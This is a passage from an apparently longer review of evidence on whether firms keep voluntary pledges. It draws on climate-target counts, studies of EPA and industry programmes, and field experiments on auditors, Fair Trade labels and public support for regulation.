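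A different mix of industries cannot explain the whole gap. Even if the 291 firms without mandatory disclosure all came from the sectors with the highest success rates, and each sector's success rate were the same everywhere, the gap would be about 12 points, less than the 15 observed. But Jiang and colleagues compared the raw totals, and countries with disclosure laws differ from others in many ways besides industry. For example, firms in common-law countries, such as the United States, achieved their targets more often than firms in civil-law countries.

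The result also provides little evidence about regulatory backstops, because a firm pays a carbon price on its emissions whether or not it has made or kept a pledge. A general disclosure law makes a firm publish information but may leave it free to abandon a voluntary target. Jiang and colleagues favour rules that would require firms to disclose their targets and report progress every year, which would make it harder for a target to disappear. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate-disclosure rule covering certain targets in 2024, but efforts to rescind it continue, according to *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026).

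### Scores for 161 voluntary schemes

The best count across industries comes from McCarthy and Morling's *Using regulation as a last resort* (RSPB, 2015). They searched the web for voluntary schemes, mostly in Europe, North America and Australasia, and found enough information to score 161 of them on up to three dimensions each. About two-thirds of these schemes dealt with environmental problems, and the rest with matters such as advertising, labelling and safety.

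| | Target achievement | Target ambition | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0) | Up to 50% of targets met | No better than business as usual, or too weak for the policy goal | Up to 50% of relevant firms |
| Medium (0.5) | 51–75% met | Beyond business as usual, or close to what the goal requires | 51–75% of firms |
| High (1) | Over 75% met | Well beyond business as usual, or enough for the goal | Over 75% of firms |
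| Schemes with a score | 91% | 30% | 52% |
| Share of those scoring low | 64% | 78% | 57% |

For schemes that set rules rather than targets, they used the compliance rate instead. They counted a target as met if the result came within 10% of it.

McCarthy and Morling give an example of why achievement alone can mislead. Suppose half of an industry joins a scheme to cut pollution by 20%, and four-fifths of the members comply. If the other firms do nothing, the industry's pollution falls by only 8%. They therefore multiplied each scheme's scores together, so that a zero on any dimension made the overall score zero. 82% of the schemes scored zero overall.

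The schemes did much worse than the 2020 climate targets, with 64% doing poorly on target achievement. Subject matter explains part of the difference, since 53% of environmental schemes scored low on achievement, compared with 88% of the others. The two counts also measure different things, since the climate targets were for individual firms and the schemes were for whole industries. Schemes with higher uptake tended to achieve more of their targets, which fits the worry about free-riding, though the correlation was weak.

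The most relevant result is that schemes did better when they operated alongside regulations or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation. Of these schemes, 34% had no low scores on any dimension assessed, compared with 8% of all other schemes. Existing measures and threats seemed to work about equally well.

Subject matter alone cannot explain a contrast this large. Even if every scheme under government pressure had been environmental, the higher success rate of environmental schemes would have produced a contrast of only about 23% to 15%. But the comparison has serious weaknesses. McCarthy and Morling found information about government pressure for only 39% of the schemes. They put all the others into the comparison group, including those for which they had no information, and they call the result "indicative only". If some of those schemes did face a threat, the comparison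 group also contains threatened schemes. Hindsight may also have affected the judgement of which threats were credible.

McCarthy and Morling scored only 16% of the schemes on all three dimensions. Missing information can make a scheme look better, because it can't do badly on a dimension that wasn't scored. Only one of the schemes with an overall score above zero was scored on all three. McCarthy and Morling did not formally assess the quality of their sources, which included press releases and industry's own reports.

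The RSPB, the British bird conservation charity that published the report, also has an interest in its conclusion. It campaigns for laws to protect wildlife, and in the report it argues against the British government's policy of regulating only as a last resort. The RSPB published its scoring rules and the scores of individual schemes, so others can check the scoring. Three academics reviewed a draft.

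### Targets for 2030 and beyond

Most current climate targets are not yet due, so researchers can only measure progress. Tonello presents data from the Conference Board, a business research group, on companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms. Among those with a Scope 1 target, 58% reported flat or rising Scope 1 emissions between 2021 and 2025. The figure was 40% for Scope 2 and 62% for Scope 3, which covers emissions elsewhere in the value chain, such as those from suppliers and customers' use of the product.

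Tonello notes that these figures do not prove that a company will miss its target. A company with a 2015 baseline may have made its cuts before 2021, and one with an intensity target can meet it without reducing its total emissions. But in a poll of corporate sustainability executives, only 24% were confident of meeting most of their targets. Asked what might lead their company to adjust or delay a target, 55% chose capital, cost or return on investment, the most common answer.

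Some companies have already changed their targets. Trellis, a trade publication, reports that in 2025 HSBC delayed its net-zero target for its own operations by two decades, to 2050. PepsiCo weakened its 2030 goals and moved its net-zero date from 2040 to 2050, while Intel dropped a commitment on supply-chain emissions. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2025) found a similar shift among the world's 30 largest food and agriculture firms, which were dropping or delaying short-term targets while longer-term pledges became more common. The total number of targets stayed stable, so counting the firms with targets would not have shown the change. Anyone counting outcomes in 2030 will need a record of the original pledges.

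Researchers have also begun to ask whether pledging changes emissions. Sun and colleagues studied more than 700 firms, some of which had adopted science-based targets, which a non-profit certifies as consistent with the Paris climate agreement. They compared changes in adopters' emissions with those of similar firms that had not adopted targets. A small group of early adopters improved after four or five years, but the study found no consistent effect across all adopters. Most adopters had set their targets in 2020 or 2021, so Sun and colleagues consider it too early to draw a definite conclusion.

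In *Corporate net zero targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) followed 1,972 large companies, mostly in high-emitting sectors. The number that had pledged to reach net-zero emissions by around the middle of the century rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Dietz and Hastreiter compared changes in emissions at companies that had pledged with changes at companies that had not yet pledged, matching them on size, emissions, region, sector and the quality of their climate management.

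Emissions tended to fall slightly more at the companies that had pledged, but the margin of error always included zero, so the pledges may have had a modest effect or none. The data also ended in 2023 or earlier, only a few years after most of the pledges. A firm that promised net zero by 2050 hasn't broken its pledge if its emissions are still flat after three years. Some firms may be waiting for cheaper technology or clearer government policy, though waiting does more damage to the climate even if they eventually meet their targets.

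Dietz and Hastreiter did find that companies that pledged made more progress on demanding management practices, such as planning for different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price. However, some of this improvement began in the year before the pledge, and companies with better climate management were more likely to pledge. Companies may therefore have been announcing a change that was already under way. This selection effect could also explain why a 2025 study by Acharya and colleagues, which Dietz and Hastreiter cite, found lower emissions at firms with net-zero pledges. That study compared firms at one point in time, so it could not show whether the pledges came before the lower emissions.

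### What counts can show about causes

Every firm in the 2020 sample had a quantified target with a deadline, yet 39% did not report success, so a quantified target is not enough to ensure follow-through. The sample cannot show whether quantified targets help, because it contains no firms with vague targets for comparison.

We can learn even less from counts about third-party verification. McCarthy and Morling recommend independent monitoring but did not compare the scores of schemes with and without it. Tonello reports that about 70% of S&P 500 companies had outside assurance of their Scope 1 and Scope 2 data in 2024. The assurers checked whether the emissions figures were sound, which is different from checking whether the company was on course to meet its target.

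Schemes do differ in their regulatory backstops, but governments choose where to apply pressure. Threats will look more effective than they are if governments mostly threaten industries that can comply cheaply, and less effective if they threaten only the most reluctant industries. The difference between 34% and 8% is compatible with either pattern.

A high success rate doesn't show that pledges changed what firms did, either. Sun and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Giesekam and colleagues, which found that firms met many science-based targets in the same year the certifying body approved them, so they may have made most of the emissions cuts before they asked for approval.

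## Comparisons of firms that joined voluntary programmes with firms that did not

When only some eligible firms joined a voluntary programme, researchers can estimate the pledge's additional effect by comparing members with non-members. They need pollution data on both groups. In the United States, larger factories must by law report their releases of listed chemicals every year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The figures are the factories' own estimates, but a factory cannot lawfully stop reporting because it is behind on a target. Many firms did stop reporting when they were behind on their 2020 climate targets.

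### Building a comparison group

The simplest method subtracts the non-members' change in emissions from the members' change. If members cut emissions by 30% and non-members by 20%, the gap is 10 percentage points. Researchers then allow for observable differences between firms, such as size, industry, past emissions and local regulation. They cannot observe managers' plans in the same way, so a selection effect may remain. For example, managers who have already ordered cleaner equipment may be more likely to join.

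One way to deal with this is to find something that influenced whether firms joined but did not otherwise affect their pollution. Suppose a regulator picks some firms at random and invites them to a programme a year before the rest. Of the firms invited early, 60% join, compared with 20% of the others. Emissions fall by 24% among the firms invited early and by 20% among the others. The early invitation therefore raises membership by 40 percentage points and the average cut by 4 points, so joining reduces emissions by a further 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points at the firms that join because they were invited early. Managers' plans don't distort this result, because random selection should make them similar in both groups.

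Real programmes rarely invite firms at random, so most studies estimate each factory's probability of joining from its characteristics, then check whether factories with a higher probability cut their emissions more. This works only if at least one variable used to estimate that probability affects pollution solely by changing whether a factory joins. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, used the order in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited firms as such a variable. But the EPA began with the 600 firms that had the largest releases, and those firms may have been able to cut more emissions cheaply, so Vidovic and Khanna also had to control for how much each factory emitted.

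Even a perfect correction for which firms choose to join leaves a comparison that measures only the difference between members and non-members. If a threatened law leads every firm in an industry to cut emissions by 20%, the difference is zero, even though the threat worked. The difference also disappears if members learn a cheaper way to reduce pollution and non-members copy it.

### The 33/50 programme

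In 1991 the EPA started its first voluntary programme, 33/50, which aimed to cut national releases and transfers of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency invited about 8,100 companies, and the roughly 1,300 that joined had produced more than 60% of the 1988 emissions. According to the EPA, the country reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

The numerical target applied to the whole country. Firms did not have to promise any particular cut and could drop out without a penalty. The EPA gave them a certificate when they joined and another if they eliminated their releases of the chemicals or cut them by more than 100 million pounds. It also described membership as "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that members would get no relief from normal enforcement and non-members no extra scrutiny. A firm could therefore join,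 do little and break no promise, so the national result is little evidence of whether members followed through.

The national total also included cuts that the programme could not have caused, such as those made between 1988 and 1991, before it began, and those made by non-members. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the law was phasing them out anyway. The public register put pressure on firms whether or not they joined. Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* describes companies that approached the EPA and promised to improve as soon as an advertisement named them among the large polluters.

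Researchers disagree about how much of the remaining fall the programme caused. *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999) studied chemical firms and found, after correcting for selection, that members had reduced their toxic releases by more than non-members. *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2007) looked at firms in 19 industry groups and attributed the fall between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* (Gamper-Rabindran, 2006) examined individual factories and also found little sign that the programme had reduced emissions. It counted every factory of a member firm as a participant because it lacked data on which factories had taken part.

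Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study used a list of the individual factories that had committed to the programme. Its figures, before correction for selection, show how much the comparison with non-participants depends on the sample.

| Fall in emissions of the 17 chemicals, 1991–1995 | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| All firms with EPA data (1,287 and 6,143) | 41.8% | 30.4% |
| Publicly traded firms in the study (197 and 171) | 42.4% | 43.6% |
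| All factories of member firms (1,060 and 5,751) | 52.3% | 39.5% |
| Factories of member firms in the study (126 and 1,908) | 46.3% | 42.8% |

Members did better than non-members by 11 points across all firms, but slightly worse among publicly traded firms. Perhaps publicly traded firms were already under enough pressure from investors and the press that membership added little, while smaller private firms that stayed out had less reason to act.

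In their main analysis, Vidovic and Khanna compared the 126 committed factories with the other 1,908 factories owned by member firms. They chose this comparison because the EPA recognised a whole company even if only one of its factories took part, so an individual factory gained nothing extra by committing. They found no significant effect on emissions and concluded that programmes without rewards or penalties are unlikely to work.

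That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. The 1,908 factories belonged to companies that had also made the pledge, and head offices may have told all their factories to cut emissions. If so, the programme could have had a large effect without producing any gap between the two groups. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) used a wider comparison. In the 2009 version, which included factories whose parent firms had never joined, participation was associated with a significant fall in emissions.

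Orders from head office could explain why those two studies disagree, but not the whole dispute. Vidovic and Khanna's 2007 study and Gamper-Rabindran's both compared members with firms outside the programme, and neither found that the programme caused the decline. The programme probably achieved less than the EPA's total suggests, and may have achieved nothing.

### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

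The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Members of the main trade association had to follow codes of management practice, but at first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not punish those that fell short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other American chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After joining, members did not improve faster than non-members, and some of the results suggested that they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

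Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and correcting for selection into the programme. Membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so members were roughly four years behind.

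The same two researchers found a better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), which estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. This may be because an accident damages the company's own equipment and interrupts production, whereas neighbours bear much of the harm from pollution. The company would then have its own reasons to follow the safety codes, even if nobody was checking. The association later required members to have third-party certification, so these results mainly describe the programme before it had outside checks.

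The ISO 14001 standard has had outside auditors from the start, who check whether a facility has a working system for managing its environmental effects, with written procedures, trained staff and regular internal reviews. They do not require the facility to limit its emissions to a set amount. Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), compared certified and uncertified American facilities that were subject to the Clean Air Act. After they corrected for selection, certified facilities spent less time in breach of the act.

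The contrast with Responsible Care fits the view that outside audits make members do what they promised, but the programmes also differ in other ways. Chemical firms had to accept Responsible Care to belong to their trade association, so some may have had no interest in it. Facilities chose ISO 14001 on its own merits, and customers could ask to see the certificate. The studies also measured different outcomes. A facility can obey the law more consistently without polluting less than its competitors, especially if it already emits less than its permit allows.

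ISO 14001 audits are also a weaker check than the word "audit" suggests, because facilities pay their own auditors and don't have to publish the findings. Researchers later tested this payment arrangement in an experiment in Gujarat, India.

### Metal finishers and a threatened rule

At the end of 1997 the EPA and several trade associations launched the Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers, firms that plate and coat metal parts. The programme had seven goals for 2002. Members promised, for example, to use 50% less water and 25% less energy than in 1992 and to release 90% less of certain organic chemicals. A separate resource centre collected members' yearly reports, judged whether they had met the goals and gave them technical help. It did not give the EPA data that could identify individual facilities, so members that fell short had little to fear from the regulator.

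The industry also faced possible regulation. In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on waste water from metal-products factories, and in 2001 it proposed stricter ones and argued against exempting metal finishers. The threat therefore looked credible until 2003, when the EPA exempted them from the final rule. It did so because its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the industry's job shops, which finish parts for other companies.

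Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, used this overlap to compare the effects of the programme and the threat. They studied 199 facilities, of which 65 had joined before 2000. Between 1995 and 2003, average air emissions fell by 7% among members and 56% among non-members. These averages are unreliable because emissions vary greatly from year to year and a few large polluters dominate them. If 1996 is used as the starting year, emissions fell by 30% among members and 46% among non-members. Brouhle and colleagues therefore averaged emissions over pairs of years and analysed proportional changes at each facility.

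Members of the main trade association were 38 percentage points more likely to join than similar facilities outside it. Facilities in states with stricter environmental rules or larger donations to environmental groups were also more likely to join. The data did not show that the programme drew firms that had already made most of the cuts, although its 1992 baseline could have attracted them. On average, emissions rose between 1993 and 1996 at the facilities that later joined and fell at the others.

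Over the whole period, the estimated effect of joining was not statistically significant, and Brouhle and colleagues concluded that the programme yielded few additional reductions, if any. Their estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. The central estimate is that a facility certain to join would have total air emissions about 74% lower than one certain to stay out, but the 95% range, calculated from the standard error, runs from about 95% lower to about 50% higher.

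The results were clearer when Brouhle and colleagues divided the period in two. Until 1999–2000, members seemed to cut their emissions by less than non-members, although the difference was significant on only one of the two measures. After that, members cut theirs by more. The estimates are too large to take literally, but the shift in direction is informative. The approaching 2002 deadline and the stricter limits proposed by the EPA may explain the change, but members may also have needed several years to use what they had learned from the programme. The study cannot separate these explanations.

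Brouhle and colleagues measured the threat by the share of each facility's emissions that came from chemicals covered by the proposed rule. Facilities where this share fell also cut their total emissions more, in both periods and whether or not they had joined. For example, if a facility emits 60 pounds of covered chemicals and 40 pounds of others, cutting the covered chemicals by 30 pounds lowers their share from 60% to 43%, while cutting the others by 30 pounds raises it to 86%. So facilities that made large cuts tended to concentrate on the covered chemicals.

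This is reasonable evidence that the threat mattered, but it has several weaknesses. Firms may have had other reasons to target those chemicals, which included metals that the voluntary programme also covered. The proposed rule concerned waste water, while the study measured air pollution, on the reasoning that the same processes produce both. The average share fell by only about three percentage points, which the study estimates is equivalent to a cut in emissions of roughly 9%. The threat may have had a larger effect by putting pressure on every facility at once, but measuring that would require a comparison with a similar industry that faced no threat.

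### Inspections and explicit threats

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found evidence that regulators do not get better results by threatening individual firms until they sign up, even if a threatened law helps. They studied American facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under an EPA policy, a facility could report its own violations in return for lower penalties and commit to policing its own compliance. They examined which facilities went on to improve their compliance practices and results.

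Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments if regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. These findings seem to conflict, because inspections are also a threat.

These findings are compatible because an explicit threat can stop affecting a firm once it joins, while inspections continue to affect it afterwards. Suppose a regulator threatens to fine a factory $1 million unless it joins a self-policing scheme. Joining costs almost nothing, but the scheme requires internal audits that cost $400,000 a year. If joining ends the threat, the factory avoids the fine by signing and loses nothing by skipping the audits. Now suppose that nobody threatens the factory before it joins, but inspectors visit often, and skipping the audits would lead to expected fines of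 $600,000 a year. Doing the audits would then save the factory $200,000 a year.

A threat also changes which firms join. Without one, most members are firms that want to improve or expect it to be easy. A threat brings in reluctant firms too, which are more likely to do the minimum. Short and Toffel suggest that coercion may also weaken managers' sense that they ought to comply. All three explanations predict the same result, and the study does not show how much each contributes.

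Inspecting competitors may help because a firm that spends money on compliance is then less likely to lose business to one that does not. It may also remind managers that the regulator is active in their industry.

These findings are consistent with the case for a regulatory backstop. They fit the threat-based models, in which firms lose their reason to comply once the threat of regulation is gone. Joining the programme did not end that threat for metal finishers, since the EPA later proposed stricter limits.

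Short and Toffel's study may understate how well inspections and threats work, because regulators choose which facilities to inspect and threaten, and may choose those they distrust. Short and Toffel took past compliance into account and found that facilities with poor records were much less likely to follow through, but regulators may know things that the records don't show. The facilities had also committed only to obey existing law, so the findings may not apply to pledges to do more than the law requires, which inspectors can't enforce.

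### Which features the comparisons support

The programmes differ in several features at once.

| Programme | Target for each member | Outside check | Penalty or threat | Members compared with non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | None; the national target was numerical | Public register of self-reported emissions | No penalty for missing the target or leaving | Disputed: larger cuts or no difference |
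| Responsible Care, at first | Codes of practice, no required emissions cuts | None | None in practice | More pollution, fewer accidents |
| ISO 14001 | A management system, no required emissions cuts | Auditors whom the facility pays | Loss of the certificate | Less time in breach of the law |
| Strategic Goals Program | Numbers, a baseline and a date | Resource centre assessed members' reports | A proposed rule for the whole industry | Smaller cuts at first, larger ones later |

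The evidence is strongest for regulatory pressure that continues after a firm joins. The results for the metal finishers and for Short and Toffel's facilities both support this, as do other findings. Metal finishers that inspectors had visited more often in 1995 and 1996 tended to make larger cuts afterwards. Ohio's Tox-Minus programme asked companies to reduce toxic releases, and participants cut emissions subject to the Clean Air Act by significantly more than non-participants, according to *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016), an EPA working paper. This evidence is only moderately strong, because none of these studies assigned threats or inspections at random.

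The case for third-party verification is weaker, since it depends mainly on the contrast between Responsible Care and ISO 14001. In 2008, Darnall and Sides tried to test the effect of verification more broadly. They pooled nine earlier studies and separated programmes whose members monitored themselves from those that required outside certification. Across all the programmes, participants did no better than non-participants. But each group contained only a few studies, and certified programmes may also differ in their goals and in the firms they attract. The nine studies date from 1999 to 2007, so they may overlap with the research on 33/50 and Responsible Care described above.

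Darnall thought that weak goals were partly to blame, according to *Study* (2008), a report on the research in the trade magazine Environmental Protection. She suggested that non-participants may have set stronger goals, and that specific and challenging goals lead to better results. The metal finishers had such goals, yet members seem to have lagged behind non-members for the first few years. The 33/50 target didn't apply to any particular firm. So a quantified target may help when it binds each member, but these comparisons don't isolate its effect.

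Compliance cost probably matters, although the evidence is indirect. Metal finishers with higher emissions in 1996 made larger proportional cuts, and Brouhle and colleagues suggest that these facilities could still make cheap improvements. Some of that pattern could be chance, because a facility with unusually high emissions one year will tend to report lower emissions later even if it changes nothing.

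There is even less evidence on competitor coverage. Short and Toffel's result suggests that pressure on competitors helps, but it concerns inspections, not the share of the market that had joined. The effect of market rewards is hard to assess because none of the studies compared otherwise similar programmes with and without them. Khanna and Damon found that public recognition gave firms a strong incentive to join 33/50, but the EPA gave out its first certificate before a firm had cut anything.

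Even where members did better, the improvements were usually modest. Brouhle and colleagues cite a study of Climate Wise, an EPA energy programme, in which members' fuel use fell only for the first few years. Members of another programme, Climate Challenge, did no better than non-members and may have done worse. A 2007 review in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, examined case studies and found no convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements. It concluded that voluntary programmes are hard to justify when a government wants major changes in behaviour.

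## Experiments on auditors and on public support for regulation

Firms choose whether to join a voluntary programme, so comparing members with non-members always leaves some doubt about the programme's effect. Random assignment would avoid this problem, but researchers almost never randomise whole pledges. They can randomise only the invitation to join, because a pledge assigned to a firm is no longer voluntary. A government also cannot easily threaten half the firms in a market with a law and exempt the rest, and if half of them make a pledge, the sales of the other half may change too. Researchers would have to assign the threat to entire industries, and there are too few similar industries for randomisation to even out the differences between them. Many pledges also run for a decade or more, so testing them in full would take that long.

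Some parts of the mechanism are easier to randomise. Researchers have varied who pays an auditor, what shoppers read on a label, and what people know about an industry's voluntary efforts when asked whether they support a law. These experiments bear on third-party verification, market reward and the regulatory backstop, respectively.

### Auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own environmental auditors, as facilities certified under ISO 14001 do. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative.

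Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to commission an audit every year. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured the pollution and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about $800.

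The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly selected 233 of them for a reformed system that ran for two years, and the other 240 stayed in the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant, about $480 on average | A central pool, $900 on average |
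| Who checks the auditor | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat 20% of the readings unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | From the second year, pay ranges from $700 to $1,050 |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some of the plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a form of air pollution, auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making up figures that would show compliance without attracting attention.

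Across eight pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system reported about 85% of readings as within the limit, while the repeat measurements found only 56%. The reformed system cut this 29-percentage-point gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time were 18 points less likely to report a reading within the limit at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

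About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also lower at plants in the reformed system, by 0.21 standard deviations (95% range about 0.02 to 0.41). A standard deviation is large here because a few plants pollute very heavily. For one common measure of water pollution, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, when the legal limit is 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends heavily on the worst polluters. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine, since other samples from the same plants were also bad.

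The share of readings within the limit rose by a statistically insignificant 3 percentage points. The regulator's penalties help explain why. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Suppose a closure would cost any plant $100,000 and cleaner equipment costs $30,000. If an accurate report brings a 10% chance of closure, the plant expects to lose $10,000 and does nothing. If it brings a 70% chance, the plant expects to lose $70,000 and buys the equipment. In terms of the condition for keeping a pledge, better audits raised the chance of detection (d) at every plant, but the expected loss from being detected (S) was large only for the dirtiest plants.

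The audit reform also did not significantly change the share of plants that avoided audits. Around 30% of plants submitted no report in a typical year, although the rules allowed the regulator to close them for it. Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the ordinary system were among those that didn't report, much like the firms that stopped reporting on their 2020 climate targets when they fell behind.

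The experiment tested the reforms as a package because there were too few plants to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. Auditors could take higher pay and still misreport if nobody repeated their measurements, and repeat measurements would do less if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win customers. The pollution levels that auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus helped on its own, but something else could have changed between the two years. The experiment also compared two kinds of audit, so it does not show how much better either is than no audit. Two years may be too short to reveal problems such as collusion between auditors and the colleges that check them.

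The result is hard to apply to voluntary pledges, mainly because Gujarat's plants had to obey legal limits and a regulator received the audit reports. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants that submitted audits had their utilities cut off at least once. A company that has only made a pledge may face no such penalty, so an accurate report on it might change nothing. The finding about auditors probably applies more widely than the finding about pollution, because an auditor who depends on the client for future work has a reason to be lenient whether the standard is a law or a promise. Even so, someone independent has to choose the auditors and run the pool that pays them. A trade association could do this, but its own members would want good reports.

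### Auditors in supply chains

Many companies already use private audits to enforce standards on their suppliers. Clothing and electronics brands, for example, require factories to follow codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety. These audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012 auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. A few weeks later a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

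In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory and prevent permanent differences between factories from distorting the results. They counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as blocked exits and pay below the minimum wage, and left out others, such as violations of the right to organise.

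Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, which agrees with the Gujarat experiment. Teams also reported fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before. Short and colleagues suggest that returning auditors tend to look for the problems they already know about and may come to sympathise with the managers. Less experienced and less trained teams reported fewer violations too, perhaps because they did not know how to spot a falsified payroll or signs of child labour when the children were absent.

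All-male teams also reported fewer violations than other teams. This may be because most of the workers were women, and auditors told Short and colleagues in interviews that female workers speak more openly to other women.

These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat results because nobody randomised the teams or repeated the inspections. A returning auditor might find fewer violations because the factory has fixed them, although Short and colleagues allowed for the number of earlier audits and for follow-up visits with a narrower scope. Factories whose suppliers paid might also have differed from the others at the time of the audit. This seems less likely, because the brands nearly always decided who would pay, and the interviews indicated that a supplier's record did not affect the decision. The study also measured only what auditors reported, so it cannot show how many violations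 they overlooked or whether stricter audits made the factories safer.

Still, the two studies suggest that calling an auditor "independent" is not enough for strong verification. It also matters who chooses the auditor, who pays, how long the same people stay with a client, and whether they have the skills to find problems. Short and colleagues cite other research in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. Competition, which normally benefits customers, can therefore make audits worse when the customer is the firm being audited.

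### Shoppers and ethical labels

If no regulator enforces a pledge, customers may have to punish companies that break it. Customers say in surveys that they care a great deal, though they may say this because it sounds good. In a 2006 survey, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents more per pound for Fair Trade coffee, a premium of about 16%. To avoid relying on what people say, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, tested what shoppers did in 26 stores of an American grocery chain.

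Fair Trade certification guarantees farmers a minimum price and prohibits forced and child labour. Shoppers cannot see or taste whether a coffee meets these standards, so they have to rely on outside organisations that inspect producers and license the label. In the experiment, the two best-selling Fair Trade coffees in the stores' self-service bins sometimes carried the Fair Trade label and sometimes a generic placebo label. The placebo was included because any new label might attract attention. At the same price, sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

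In a further experiment, Hainmueller and colleagues raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive coffee held fairly steady after an 8% increase, so revenue from it would have risen by about 8%. When the cheaper coffee's price rose by 9%, shoppers switched to cheap unlabelled alternatives and its sales fell by 30%, which would have cut revenue from it by about 24% (1.09 × 0.70 ≈ 0.76).

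A market reward can therefore exist but be too small to pay for a costly promise. Some shoppers wanted the ethical product only if it cost them nothing extra, and a firm that sells mainly to such shoppers would have to bear the cost itself. The two groups in the experiment were buying similar products in the same shops, which suggests that whether a pledge has a market reward depends partly on the type of customer.

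Unlike a company's announcement, the Fair Trade label is available to a trader only while it meets the standards, so the extra sales count towards M in the condition for keeping a pledge. But the label combined an ethical claim with a trusted certifier, and comparing it with a placebo cannot show how much of the increase an unverified claim would have produced. The experiment also did not test how shoppers would react to news of a broken promise. Coffee is a cheap, frequent purchase, and buyers see the label as they choose. Customers of other industries may find it harder to connect a product with a pledge.

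### Voluntary programmes and support for a law

When customers will not pay enough to make a pledge worth keeping, the prospect of regulation may be a firm's main reason to keep it. But making the pledge can itself reduce that prospect. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports survey experiments on how voters, activists and government officials respond to firms' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, as the model of Maxwell and colleagues would predict.

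Voluntary pledges reduced public support for regulation most when every company in the industry had joined. Full participation therefore has a drawback, even though it removes the worry that firms outside the pledge will undercut those inside it. An industry that wants to avoid regulation may do better with a weak pledge that everyone signs than with a strong one that only some firms would accept.

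Lower public support may also make firms more likely to break the pledge, depending on how much a breach would revive that support. The sole producer from the earlier example keeps its pledge if a breach would revive public support and raise the chance of a law from 10% to 40%. If people have lost interest and a breach would raise the chance to only 20%, the expected cost of the breach falls from $9 million to $3 million, and the company breaks its pledge.

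In the first case the pledge has replaced the law but remains credible, while in the second it has weakened the threat of regulation that would have pushed companies to keep it. The fall in public support for regulation does not show which case is more realistic. The 2020 climate targets give some reason to expect the second, because journalists hardly ever reported when companies missed them.

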